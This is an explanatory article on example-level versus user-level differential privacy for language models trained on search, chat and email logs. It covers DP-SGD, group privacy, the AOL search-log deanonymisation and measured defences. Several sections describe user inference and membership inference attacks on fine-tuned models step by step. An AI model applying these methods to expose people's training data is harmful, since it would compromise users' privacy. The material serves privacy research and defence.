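# User-level and example-level differential privacy for language models trained on interaction logs

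## Interaction logs and what differential privacy promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a computation's result can depend on any one part of its input. For a language model, it limits what the model can reveal about a piece of its training data. Whoever trains the model must choose the size of that piece in advance. Example-level differential privacy protects a single record, such as one search query, while user-level differential privacy protects everything one person contributed. The two guarantees differ when each person contributes many records, as people do in interaction logs.

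An interaction log is a digital service's record of how people use it: search queries, chats with an assistant, emails, text typed on a phone keyboard, code completions that a programmer accepted or rewrote. Several large companies now train models on such logs. Euronews (2026) reported in July that Google had updated its Search services' privacy settings so that it can save search histories, uploaded media and AI responses and train generative models on them. According to Google's *Find & manage Search Services History*, the company disconnects this data from the user's account before training and keeps it for up to four years. Users can turn off this saving. OpenAI also trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out, according to its March 2026 policy page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. A later version adds that when a user rates an answer, OpenAI may train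 on the whole conversation, even if that user has opted out.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) gave programmers a similar notice. From April 24, the company would train on inputs, outputs, code snippets and surrounding context from individual accounts of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless users opted out. GitHub wants the data to improve its models. After adding interaction data from Microsoft employees, it saw users accept more of the model's suggestions in several programming languages. Retention periods also matter, because the longer a company keeps a log, the more records it holds from each person. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) extended the period to five years for users who allow training and kept it at 30 days for those who do not.

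All four companies say they will filter, obscure or reduce personal information, but none promises differential privacy in these notices. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a survey written largely at Google, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) consider de-identification and similar methods increasingly inadequate because attackers can link supposedly anonymous records with outside information.

### Who contributes how much

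Researchers study the problem with public datasets that stand in for company logs. *Mind the Privacy Unit! User-Level Differential Privacy for Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses emails from employees of the energy company Enron. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* (Charles, Ganesh and colleagues, 2024) uses posts from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and CC-News, a collection of news articles in which each web domain counts as one user.

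| Dataset | Contributor | Training records | Contributors | Median per contributor | Mean per contributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | email sender | 240,173 | about 18,000 | 2 | 13.2 |
| Stack Overflow | site user | 135,818,730 | 342,477 | about 128 | about 397 |
| CC-News | web domain | 708,241 | 8,759 | about 16 | about 81 |

In all three sets the mean is several times the median, which indicates a few very heavy contributors. The most prolific Enron sender has 5,049 records, or 2% of the set, while the less active half of the senders together supply under 8%. The logs of a search engine or a chatbot are probably not much more even, given how differently people use them.

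### The definition

Write A for the training procedure, with all its random choices, and D and D′ for two neighbouring datasets, meaning datasets that differ by one protected unit. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy, read "epsilon, delta", if for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

An outcome is a trained model. Training is random, so the same data can produce many different models. The formula compares how likely training is to produce a given kind of model when the unit is in the data and when it is not. Either dataset can go on the left side of the formula, so the limit applies in both directions.

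Epsilon is easiest to understand as a limit on how much seeing the model can change an observer's odds that a certain query was in the training log. If delta is zero, she can use Bayes' rule to multiply her prior odds by the ratio of the two probabilities in the formula, which is at most e^ε. When epsilon is 1, this limit is about 2.7. Even odds can then rise to at most 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%, and a probability of one in a thousand can rise only to about 2.7 in a thousand.

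The factor grows quickly with epsilon, though, from about 20 at an epsilon of 3 to nearly 3,000 at 8 and about 22,000 at 10. Ponomareva and colleagues describe epsilon values under one as strong and values under ten as a reasonable choice. Taken literally, a factor of 22,000 permits near certainty. The argument for tolerating such values is that the definition assumes an adversary who may know every other record in the dataset and have large computing resources, while a real attacker usually knows far less. That last claim is a judgement about attackers and does not follow from the formula. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore recommend also testing for memorised data, especially when epsilon is large.

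Delta loosens the limit by a small probability. A procedure that published each record in full with probability delta, and otherwise released nothing, would satisfy the definition. If delta were one over the number of records, this procedure would expose one record on average, so trainers set delta lower. A common choice is 1/n^1.1, where n is the number of protected units. For Stack Overflow, Charles and colleagues used the number of examples as n, which gave a delta of 1.13 × 10⁻⁹. Using the number of users would have given a looser delta of about 8 × 10⁻⁷.

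A single (ε, δ) pair only partly describes a training run's privacy guarantee. The same run satisfies the definition for a curve of pairs, with a smaller delta wherever epsilon is larger, and two runs that agree at one point can differ elsewhere. For reasons like this, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *(ε, δ) Considered Harmful*, call current reporting incomplete and potentially misleading, and recommend reporting Gaussian differential privacy instead. Experiments on language models still usually report an (ε, δ) pair.

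Nothing done to the model after training weakens the guarantee, as long as nobody goes back to the original data. People can prompt the model, copy it or build other systems on it, and epsilon and delta stay the same.

### Two kinds of neighbour

Everything in the formula depends on what "neighbouring" means. In NIST's *unit of privacy*, a glossary entry, the US standards institute in fact defines the privacy unit as the choice of definition for neighbouring datasets. Chua and colleagues use these two:

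- **Example-level:** D′ is D with one text record added or removed.
- **User-level:** D′ is D with all the text of one user added or removed.

If every user has exactly one record, the user-level and example-level definitions are equivalent. Otherwise they guarantee different things, even though they are written with the same symbols. OpenDP's *The Local Model*, a tutorial page from an open-source privacy project, illustrates the difference with a dataset of taxi trips. A guarantee for single trips hides whether a particular trip took place but may reveal roughly how many trips a passenger has taken, while a guarantee for whole persons hides whether the passenger took any trips at all.

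In practice, "user" means an account. One person may hold two accounts, and several people may share one; Google warns that a user's search history can include the activity of someone else on the same device. Small mismatches weaken the privacy guarantee only to a limited extent. If the account-level epsilon is 1, a person with two accounts still has protection at an epsilon of about 2, by a rule known as group privacy. The trainer does need to know which records belong to the same account, so a company that strips account identifiers from its logs must first group the records or replace the identifiers with pseudonyms.

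Some papers define neighbours by swapping one unit for another instead of adding or removing one. A swap is a removal plus an addition, so the same epsilon gives a roughly twice as strong guarantee under the swap definition. Readers therefore have to check which definition a paper uses before comparing its epsilon with another paper's.

### One step of private training

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Each training record has a gradient, a list of numbers, one for each weight in the model, that gives the direction in which the prediction error rises fastest. Ordinary training averages the gradients of a small batch of records, moves the weights a little in the opposite direction and repeats. The standard private method, DP-SGD, changes how the gradients enter that average. Most private training on user data is fine-tuning, which further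 trains a model that has already learned from public text. *Fine-tuning LLMs with user-level differential privacy* (Ganesh and Charles, 2025) gives two reasons: private training needs more computation, perhaps too much for a full training run to be practical, and fine-tuning is more likely to need private data.

One step of example-level DP-SGD goes as follows.

1. **Sample.** The trainer includes each of the N records in the batch with probability p, so that a batch holds B = pN records on average.
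2. **Compute gradients.** The computer works out a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
3. **Clip.** It replaces g by g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the gradient's length and C is the clipping norm. With C = 1, a gradient of length 4 shrinks to length 1 and a gradient of length 0.5 stays as it is. The direction never changes.
4. **Sum.** It adds up the clipped gradients.
5. **Add noise.** For every weight it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σC, and adds it to the sum.
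6. **Update.** It divides the noisy sum by B, multiplies the result by a small learning rate and subtracts that from the weights.

Clipping limits each record's gradient to length C, so adding or removing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most C, however unusual the record is. Noise proportional to C can then mask that change. The noise added to each coordinate of the sum has standard deviation σC, where σ is the noise multiplier. Privacy depends on σ and not on C itself, because raising C increases the largest possible change and the noise by the same factor.

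The sum of the useful gradients grows with the batch size but the noise does not, so DP-SGD works best with much larger batches than ordinary training. These large batches are one reason it is computationally demanding. Another is that it needs a separate gradient for every record, which most software for training neural networks does not readily provide.

### Sampling and accounting

A single noisy step uses a lot of the privacy budget if every record takes part in it. For an epsilon below 1, the textbook formula σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ))/ε gives enough noise for one release. At an epsilon of 0.5 and a delta of one in a million, σ is about 10.6. Charles and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on Stack Overflow. If each step used that much of the privacy budget, the overall guarantee would be too weak to be useful.

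Choosing each batch at random reduces the privacy loss per training step. A step reveals nothing about a record outside its batch, and an observer does not know which steps included the record. Suppose that delta is zero, that a step satisfies ε for the records in its batch, and that each record enters the batch with probability p. Adding a record to the dataset then raises the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most (1 − p) + p·e^ε, so the new epsilon is ln(1 + p(e^ε − 1)). With an original epsilon of 1 and a 1% sample, the new epsilon is about 0.017.

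Epsilon then accumulates over the steps, and an accountant keeps the tally. The word refers to a calculation, usually in a software library, that takes the noise multiplier, the sampling rate, the number of steps and a chosen delta, and returns epsilon. How the calculation adds up the steps makes a great difference. Take 2,000 steps at 0.017 each. Plain addition gives a total epsilon of 34. A sharper rule, advanced composition, exploits the fact that the random leaks of separate steps rarely all point the same way:

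total ε = √(2T ln(1/δ′)) · ε + T·ε·(e^ε − 1)

Here T is the number of steps and δ′ is a small extra delta. With δ′ at one in a million, the total falls to about 4.6 for the same training run. This sum ignores the delta that each Gaussian step would add. Modern accountants give even tighter bounds by tracking the whole distribution of the privacy loss at each step. In practice, trainers choose epsilon and delta first, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets them.

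The reduction in epsilon from sampling assumes that the trainer draws each batch independently at random. Many implementations instead shuffle the data and work through it in order, because that is faster. Charles and colleagues also shuffled, but computed epsilon as if they had sampled. They acknowledge that shuffling can give worse privacy than the calculation implies. They consider the shortcut acceptable for comparing methods, but not for guaranteeing privacy on sensitive data. The epsilons in their results are therefore best read as settings of the noise.

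### Measuring what the noise costs

Noise makes a model worse at its task, and the experiments measure the damage with validation loss and perplexity. The loss on a token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Validation loss is the average of this loss over held-out text, which the model did not train on. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 20 corresponds roughly to the uncertainty of choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both.

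Charles and colleagues report loss, while Chua and colleagues report perplexity. A loss of 3.4 corresponds to a perplexity of about 30, and a fall of 0.1 in loss cuts perplexity by nearly 10%, so a difference that looks tiny in loss can be obvious in perplexity. The two papers' results are not comparable even after conversion, because they use different models, texts and tokenizers, and a different tokenizer by itself changes the loss per token. Only the gaps between methods within one paper show how much privacy reduces model quality.

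## Why a per-query guarantee weakens as a user contributes more

Suppose a search company trains a model using example-level DP-SGD with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million. Those numbers describe the protection of a single query. A person with ten queries in the log has a weaker guarantee for all ten together, and group privacy is the rule for calculating how much weaker it is.

### Chaining the definition

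Start with a log D₀ that holds k queries from one person, and remove them one at a time. D₁ lacks one of her queries, D₂ lacks two, and D_k has none left. Each dataset in this chain is a neighbour of the next, so the definition applies at every link. At the first link,

Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] + δ

The definition also limits Pr[A(D₁) ∈ S] in terms of D₂. Substituting that limit gives

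Pr[A(D₀) ∈ S] ≤ e^(2ε) · Pr[A(D₂) ∈ S] + δ(1 + e^ε)

Every further link multiplies what has built up so far by e^ε and adds another δ. After k links the factor in front of the probability is e^(kε), so the person's epsilon is kε. The added term is δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)), a geometric series that sums to

δ · (e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

Epsilon therefore grows in proportion to the number of records, while delta grows exponentially. The table applies the rule to the search company's model.

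| Queries from one person | Epsilon | Delta | Largest factor from epsilon, e^(kε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.000001 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.0000037 | 7.4 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.000086 | 148 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.013 | about 22,000 |
| 14 | 14 | 0.70 | about 1.2 million |
| 15 | 15 | 1.9 | no guarantee |

At ten queries, delta is 0.013, which is already a serious problem. The usual ceiling is one over the number of protected units, and for the roughly 18,000 senders in the Enron set, 0.013 is about 230 times that. At 15 queries, delta exceeds 1. Since no probability is larger than 1, the inequality then holds for any procedure, including one that publishes the whole log.

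*Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (Steinke and Steinke, 2025) gives the rule in this form, but some papers use looser versions. Vadhan's earlier bound on delta was k·e^(kε)·δ, which for ten queries gives 0.22 instead of 0.013. He notes in *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k. A reader comparing two papers' group guarantees should check which formula each one used.

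The rule stops giving a guarantee when k passes ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/δ)/ε, which is about 14.4 in the example. Reducing delta to one in a billion raises this limit only to about 21, but a larger epsilon lowers it sharply. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026), in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, trained a model on 6,988 mathematics problems with an epsilon of 8, a value they describe as common in private fine-tuning, and a delta of about 1.4 in 100,000. If one person had written two of those problems, the rule would give that person an epsilon of 16 and a delta of about 0.04, and if they had written three, it would give no guarantee.

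A single training run therefore protects the heaviest users of a service least. Chua and colleagues make this their main objection to example-level guarantees, and point out that many evaluations implicitly assume one record per user. Under the search company's settings, the median Enron sender, with two records, would have an epsilon of 2. The median Stack Overflow user, with about 128 records, would have far too many for the rule to give any guarantee.

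A trainer can also use the rule to calculate the per-record guarantee needed to give a person a chosen level of protection. To give a person with 100 records an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, each record needs an epsilon of 0.01 and a delta of about six in a billion, which requires far more noise. Accountants designed for DP-SGD give tighter bounds than this general rule, but protection still weakens as k grows.

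### How close the leakage comes to the bound

Group privacy gives an upper limit on how much a user's records can leak together. The leakage reaches that limit only if adding each record to the log makes the same set of outcomes more likely by the full amount the definition allows. Records that change the model in different directions leak less.

Suppose a trainer clips every gradient to length 1, adds the gradients up and adds noise with a standard deviation of 100 to each coordinate. If all of one user's gradients have length 1 after clipping, one of that user's queries shifts the sum by 1, or 0.01 standard deviations. A thousand queries whose gradients all point in the same direction shift it by 1,000, or 10 standard deviations.

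Gradients from unrelated queries add up to less than gradients from similar ones, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost perpendicular. By Pythagoras's theorem, 1,000 perpendicular gradients of length 1 add up to a vector of length √1,000, about 32, which is 0.32 standard deviations of the noise.

Most users fall in between. The cosine of the angle between two gradients measures how closely they align, from 0 if they are perpendicular to 1 if they point the same way. If every pair of a user's k gradients has cosine c, their sum has length √(k + k(k − 1)c). The last column of the next table gives the error rate of an observer who uses the noisy sum to decide whether the user is in the data. She knows everyone else's records and the direction of the shift, and she sets her threshold so that false positives and false negatives are equally likely. Random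 guessing would give an error rate of 50%.

| One user's contribution | Shift in standard deviations | Observer's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 query | 0.01 | 49.8% |
| 1,000 queries, cosine 0 | 0.32 | 44% |
| 1,000 queries, cosine 0.01 | 1.05 | 30% |
| 1,000 queries, cosine 0.1 | 3.2 | 6% |
| 1,000 queries, cosine 1 | 10 | under 1 in a million |

Even a cosine of 0.1 between gradients makes the shift from a thousand queries about ten times as large as it would be if the queries were unrelated. The shared part of the gradients grows in proportion to the number of queries, k, while the unrelated parts grow only with its square root. The shared part dominates once k is well above 1/c, where c is the cosine. A weak common theme can therefore expose a user who has typed a thousand queries, even if it would hardly matter over ten.

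Gaussian differential privacy, mentioned earlier, describes this example exactly with one number, μ. A procedure satisfies it if deciding whether a unit is in the data is at least as hard as deciding, from a single draw, whether a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 has mean 0 or mean μ. In the noisy sum, μ is 0.01 for one query. Dong, Roth and Su (2019) prove in *Gaussian Differential Privacy* that a guarantee of μ for one record becomes kμ for a group of k records, so 1,000 queries together have a μ of 10. They regard a μ of up to 0.5 as reasonable privacy and write that at 6 or more "almost nothing is being promised".

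The formal guarantee is 10 for every user with 1,000 queries, even one whose unrelated queries move the sum by only 0.32. It has to cover the worst case, and the trainer cannot assume that any particular user's queries are unrelated.

The example also shows that multiplying epsilon by k while leaving delta unchanged does not give a valid guarantee. By Dong and colleagues' conversion formula, one query in this sum has an epsilon of about 0.034 at a delta of one in a million. Multiplying that epsilon by 1,000 gives 34. But for 1,000 aligned queries, the delta at an epsilon of 34 is above 0.9, and a delta of one in a million requires an epsilon of about 97.

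The chained formula can also overstate the privacy loss. Suppose one release has just enough noise for an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, and one user contributes 15 identical records. At an epsilon of 15, the chained formula gives a delta of 1.9, while the exact value is about 0.004. Dong and colleagues attribute this kind of overstatement to the notation, because a single epsilon and delta cannot fully describe how privacy weakens for a group. Even under the exact calculation, the user has little protection. Fifteen identical records shift the release by about 3.6 standard deviations, so the observer in the table would be wrong less than 4% of the time.

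The more repetitive a real user's queries are, the more the user resembles the rows of the table where queries overlap. Training on two queries that name the same small town changes the model's weights in some of the same ways, and so does training on queries about one illness or one family. Spelling habits and turns of phrase add to the overlap even when the subject changes.

Some overlap between a user's queries is harmless, because everyone who writes English pushes the model towards English. A shift in that direction may show that somebody added many records, but it does little to identify them. A user is exposed by what her queries have in common with each other but not with other people's.

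*Learning with User-Level Privacy*, by Levy, Sun and colleagues, studies user-level guarantees when each of n users contributes m records. In the worst case, a user contributes m copies of one record, and the extra copies add no information. If users draw their records independently from one common distribution, the error that privacy adds falls in proportion to 1/√m, because users' averages become more alike and less noise is needed to hide the differences between them. When users' distributions differ arbitrarily, more records per user bring no improvement. Levy and colleagues expect real data to lie between these extremes. Search histories differ a good deal from person to person, so it would be unwise to assume the full 1/√m improvement for them.

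A real attacker would also have to estimate the direction of the shift, which the observer in the table is assumed to know. The estimate could come from other text by the same person, for instance. Measured attacks show how well this works in practice.

### The AOL search logs

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published three months of its users' searches for researchers to study. According to AOL's notes, the file contains 21,011,340 new queries from 657,426 user IDs between March 1 and May 31, or about 32 per ID. AOL had replaced each account name with a number but left the queries unedited.

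*A Face Is Exposed for AOL Searcher No. 4417749* (Barbaro and Zeller, 2006) describes how *New York Times* reporters identified a user from search data AOL had released. The user had made hundreds of searches, ranging from "numb fingers" to a dog's bad habits. The most revealing were for landscapers in Lilburn, Georgia, several people with the surname Arnold, and homes sold in a particular subdivision of Gwinnett County (reproduced in *AOL Releases Massive Amount of Search Data*, Schneier, 2006). The reporters followed these searches to Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, who confirmed that they were hers.

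No single query in that passage identifies the searcher. Anyone in Lilburn might want a landscaper, and people search for someone named Arnold for many reasons. Together, the queries leave few candidates, and the number that AOL substituted for her name made her easier to find because it linked her queries to each other.

AOL published its search log without differential privacy, so the case is not evidence that an example-level guarantee fails. Publishing a log word for word cannot usefully satisfy the definition even for single queries, because an unusual query appears in the file if and only if it was in the log, which forces delta up to 1. A language model also does not output search histories sorted by user number, and reconstructing one from its answers would be much harder than reading a file.

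The case does show how identifying information is spread over a person's queries. With an epsilon of 1 per query, the model reveals little about whether the landscaper query was in the log. Any five queries together have an epsilon of 5, which would give some protection if only those five identified the person. But a home town, a family name or a long illness can leave traces in many searches, and an attacker may use any of them. For hundreds of queries at these settings, group privacy gives no guarantee.

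### The case for protecting single records

An example-level guarantee protects a precisely defined record. Zhao and colleagues apply one to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model attempts problems and a program checks its answers. Each protected record is one problem with its reference answer. For any test of whether a given problem was in the training set, the rate of correct detections is at most e^ε times the rate of false alarms, plus δ. With an ε of 1 and a false alarm rate of 1%, a test can detect at most about 2.7% of the problems that were in the training set.

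A per-query guarantee is what an exam board needs to hide which questions a model has seen, because the secret is the question, whoever wrote it. But most secrets in interaction logs concern people. Zhao and colleagues write that their privacy unit is a prompt, not a person, and that where training data could harm the people it describes, the unit has to match those people.

A per-record guarantee can be weaker for a whole chat. In language-model training, a record is usually a sequence of tokens, so a trainer may cut one long chat into several records. If each record has an epsilon of 1 and the chat fills four, the whole chat has an epsilon of 4. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar issue. Their model writes eight answers to each problem, and clipping each answer's gradient separately would have given each problem only a group guarantee over eight records. They instead combined the eight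 into one gradient and clipped that.

Example-level and user-level guarantees are the same when each user has one record. This can be true of a complaints form or a one-off survey, but it is seldom true of a log. Half the Enron senders have two or more records, and AOL's users averaged 32 queries in three months. A trainer could make the guarantees the same by keeping one record per person, but for Enron that would leave only about 18,000 of the 240,173 records.

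The third argument, about memorisation, is strong for text that occurs only once. Suppose an attack has a one-in-a-billion chance of recovering someone's nine-digit identity number from a model trained without it. If the number occurs in a single training record, and the model is trained with an epsilon of 1 and a delta of one in a million, the attack's chance of success rises to at most about one in a million, nearly all of it from delta. An example-level guarantee therefore gives real protection to a company worried about a stray password or card number in its logs.

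The protection weakens when the text recurs. If the same person typed the number in ten queries, the limit rises to about 1.3%, and at fifteen it disappears. People often rerun searches, paste the same address into several chats and sign every email the same way. AOL's file had about 21 million new queries but only about 10 million distinct ones, so a trainer cannot assume each text in a log occurs once. Some of those repeats were the same search by different people, which does not weaken an individual's protection in this way. Removing exact duplicates would help with pasted text, but not with a fact that someone words differently each time.

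User-level protection covers repetition within one account but not across accounts. Email replies quote earlier messages, so one person's words end up in other people's records. Thelma Arnold often looked up her friends' medical problems. A user-level guarantee would have covered all her searches about a friend's illness, but not those searches combined with what other people typed about the same friend.

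## Attacks that detect a user rather than a record

A user inference attack tests whether a model was trained on a person's data, and needs only other samples of that person's writing. For example, someone who wants to know whether a company trained a model on a colleague's emails seldom has the emails the company used, but may well have others the colleague wrote. In *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023) designed an attack that needs little enough computation to run on large language models, and measured how often it succeeds.

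User inference tests whether a model was trained on any of a person's data. The attacker uses samples of the person's writing, which may not have been in the training data themselves. The better-known attack, membership inference, tests whether an exact record was in the training data. User inference works because a model trained on some of a person's emails also gets better at predicting her other emails, which share names, subjects and turns of phrase.

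### How the attack works

The attacker needs a few texts by the person, access to the probabilities the fine-tuned model assigns to a text, and a reference model that was not trained on that person's data. Kandpal and colleagues used the model before fine-tuning as the reference. With m texts x₁ to x_m, the attack has three steps.

1. For each text, compute its log-probability under the fine-tuned model, p_θ, and under the reference model, p_ref.
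2. Subtract the second from the first and average the differences: T = (1/m) · Σ log(p_θ(xᵢ)/p_ref(xᵢ)).
3. Conclude that the person's data was in the training set if T is above a threshold τ.

The reference model corrects for how predictable a text is. A bland two-line email is likely under any model, so a high probability alone is weak evidence of who was in the training data. A chat service that returns text without probabilities would block this form of the attack.

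A lower score threshold catches more participants but also flags more non-participants. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen participant scores higher than a randomly chosen non-participant. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect attack gives 100%.

### Which users are easiest to detect

Write α for the user's share of the training data, D for the distribution of her texts and D′ for that of everyone else's. Suppose that the fine-tuned model has learned the whole mixture perfectly and that the reference model has learned the mixture without her. Kandpal and colleagues prove that her expected score then lies between two limits:

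log α + KL(D‖D′) < expected T ≤ α · χ²(D‖D′)

KL and χ² divergence both measure how much a user's texts differ from other people's, and both are zero if there is no difference. The upper bound keeps her score near zero if she supplies little data and writes much like everyone else. The lower bound guarantees a positive score if her writing is distinctive enough, even when her share of the data is small.

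Suppose 68 people supply equal amounts of email. Log α is then about −4.2, so the lower limit becomes positive once a user's typical email is more than 68 times as probable under her own distribution as under everyone else's. Over 100 tokens, an average advantage of about 4.3% per token is enough, and a signature with her name could account for all of it. However, the formula describes an average score for an idealised model, not the attack's error rate.

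### Results on emails, news and comments

Kandpal and colleagues tested the attack on two openly available GPT-Neo language models, with 125 million and 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned on half the users in each dataset and kept the other half as non-participants. They also reserved a tenth of every user's texts for the attacker and did not train on them. A "user" in CC-News is a web domain. Their version of Enron has 136 senders, most of whom sent many emails, compared with about 18,000 in the version that Chua and colleagues used.

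| Dataset | Users | Median texts per user | AUROC | Participants caught at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron | 136 | 279 | 88% | 4.4% | 27.9% |
| CC-News | 2,839 | 87 | 66% | 4.3% | 11.0% |
| Reddit comments | 5,194 | 144 | 56% | 1.5% | 7.1% |

These results, for the smaller model, fit the two limits. Each Enron sender supplies a large share of the data, and emails are full of names and addresses. Each Reddit user supplies a tiny share, and the attack does only slightly better than guessing. When the researchers used six months of Reddit comments instead of four, which nearly doubled the number of users, the AUROC fell from 60% to 56%. Most people's shares would be much smaller still in a service with millions of users, so the Enron figure is a poor guide to the average user of a search engine. It is more relevant to a model fine-tuned on one company's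 mail.

The attacker does not need many texts. The attack reached an AUROC of 73% on Enron with one email per sender and 62% on CC-News with one article per domain. Using 50 articles per domain raised the CC-News figure only to 68%. With GPT-2 as the reference model, the AUROC fell to 74% on Enron but hardly changed on CC-News.

Model size made almost no difference on CC-News, where the AUROC was 65.8% for the small model and 65.3% for the large one, although memorisation of single records usually increases with size. The attack's success correlated with how much better the model predicted new text from participants than new text from other users. Both models are small by current standards, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

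### Pooling weak evidence

Averaging over several texts helps because one document usually leaves only a faint trace in a model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured that trace in OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The study matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, then randomly chose one from each pair to insert late in training. Its reference was the institute's own run, which did not include the inserted documents.

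The attack caught only 3.8% of the documents that the model saw once, at a 1% false positive rate. Yet 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a whole collection with 80% probability at a 5% false positive rate. An attacker with a weaker reference, the published model from before that training stage, would need 87 pairs.

That experiment tested documents from the training data, so it is a pooled form of membership inference. But it also measured how training changed the model's predictions of papers it had never seen. Training on similar papers raised the log-probability of held-out arXiv papers by 0.042 per token. Including a paper in the training data added only a further 0.023.

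User inference relies on this kind of spillover between related texts, which can also cause false alarms when the related texts belong to somebody else. An engineer's emails may score highly because her colleagues' emails about the same project were in the training data, even if hers were not. An attacker therefore needs to compare her emails with those of similar people who were not in the training data, but may not have access to such emails.

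### Shared phrases and near-copies

To study users who are easier to detect than average, Kandpal and colleagues created 180 artificial users. They made each one by copying a phrase from one of a real user's texts and inserting it at a random place in all of that user's other texts. A five-token phrase raised the AUROC on CC-News from 63% to 69%, and a ten-token phrase raised it on Reddit from 56% to 65%. Longer phrases raised it more, and the largest increase was 40%.

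An email signature or a favourite expression could have the same effect. Each artificial user had 100 training documents, so even a short shared phrase gave the documents' gradients a common direction, like the weak common theme in the earlier example of a thousand queries. The gradients were no larger than those of real users, so a trainer could not have found the artificial users by looking for unusually large gradients.

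The repeated text does not have to be identical each time. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in books, fine-tuned a model on them and ran a membership inference attack. The AUROC was 59% when a sequence appeared once and 90% when it appeared ten times. The AUROC was still 87% when they changed four tokens in each repetition.

Their later study of four other models, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026), estimates that a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced adds 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and a copy with half replaced adds 13% to 19% as much. The effect depended mostly on shared tokens and only slightly on shared meaning. Retyping a search with one word changed therefore adds much more to memorisation than rewording it completely, though less than repeating it exactly. The experiments measured recovery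 of a planted sequence, but they suggest that removing exact duplicates leaves much of the repetition in a person's log intact.

### Defences without added noise

Kandpal and colleagues tried four defences that involve no noise, mostly on CC-News.

- **Limiting contributions.** Cutting each artificial user from 100 documents to five lowered the AUROC from 77% to almost 50%. This was the most effective of the four, but it needs a dataset with enough users to spare the discarded text.
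- **Removing duplicates.** Deleting exact copies within each domain lowered the AUROC from 65.7% to 59.1%. About 11% of the articles were such copies, many of them scraping errors, including a disclaimer about care homes that one site repeated some 3,000 times. The Reddit and Enron sets had no exact duplicates to begin with, and the attack still worked on them.
- **Stopping early.** The attack reached 95% of its final AUROC after 5% of the training on CC-News and 18% on Reddit. The model was still improving at that point, so stopping early enough to help would sacrifice quality.
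- **Clipping gradients.** Clipping had no effect, whether the researchers clipped each example's gradient or the whole batch's. They set the clipping norm so low that it shortened nearly every gradient.

The result for clipping matches the theory. Clipping shortens a user's gradients, but without added noise they can still push the model in the same direction.

### What example-level privacy did

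The fifth defence was example-level differential privacy, which the researchers tested on the 125-million-weight model and the Enron emails. They used a private version of Adam, a common training algorithm, and set delta to one in a million.

| Epsilon per email | Validation loss | AUROC | Participants caught at 1% false positives | At 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.77 | 64.7% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
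| 8 | 2.71 | 66.7% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| 32 | 2.67 | 67.9% | 10.3% | 10.3% |
| No differential privacy | 2.43 | 88.1% | 4.4% | 27.9% |

The attack's AUROC fell by more than 20 points, even at an epsilon of 32. Group privacy cannot explain this drop, because at an epsilon of 2 per email it gives no guarantee to anyone with more than seven emails, and these senders typically had hundreds.

Part of the drop may reflect weaker training. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.67 after a third of one pass through the data, so the private models had learned much less about anyone's emails. This would also help explain why reducing epsilon from 32 to 2 lowered the AUROC by only three points.

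Private training made the model much worse. Perplexity, converted from the loss, rose from about 11.4 without privacy to 16.0 at an epsilon of 2, a 40% increase, and it rose by 27% even at an epsilon of 32. Private training also took 24 hours instead of an hour and a half.

The difference in the column for 1% false positives could easily be chance, even though it appears to show that privacy helped the attacker. Only 68 senders were in the training data, so 4.4% is three people and 8.8% is six.

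Example-level privacy works better against attacks on records than against attacks on users. Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, fine-tuned two versions of GPT-2 and found that even a fairly large epsilon sharply reduced the success of membership inference. Reducing epsilon further made little difference.

They also planted about 92 copies of a sentence containing a secret code in the training data, making up 0.25% of the samples, and measured how highly the model ranked the true code among 1,000 candidates. At common privacy settings, group privacy gives no meaningful guarantee for that many copies, yet private training still made the code much harder to recover. An attack can therefore fail even without a formal guarantee against it, but a better attack might still succeed.

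### Lower limits from attacks, upper limits from proofs

A user-level guarantee limits every possible attack, including attacks not yet invented. The earlier limit on detecting a record also applies to detecting a user, so the true positive rate is at most e^ε times the false positive rate, plus δ. If δ is negligible, the AUROC is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

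An attack provides information in the other direction. If it achieves certain error rates, then the procedure cannot satisfy any epsilon below

ln((true positive rate − δ)/false positive rate)

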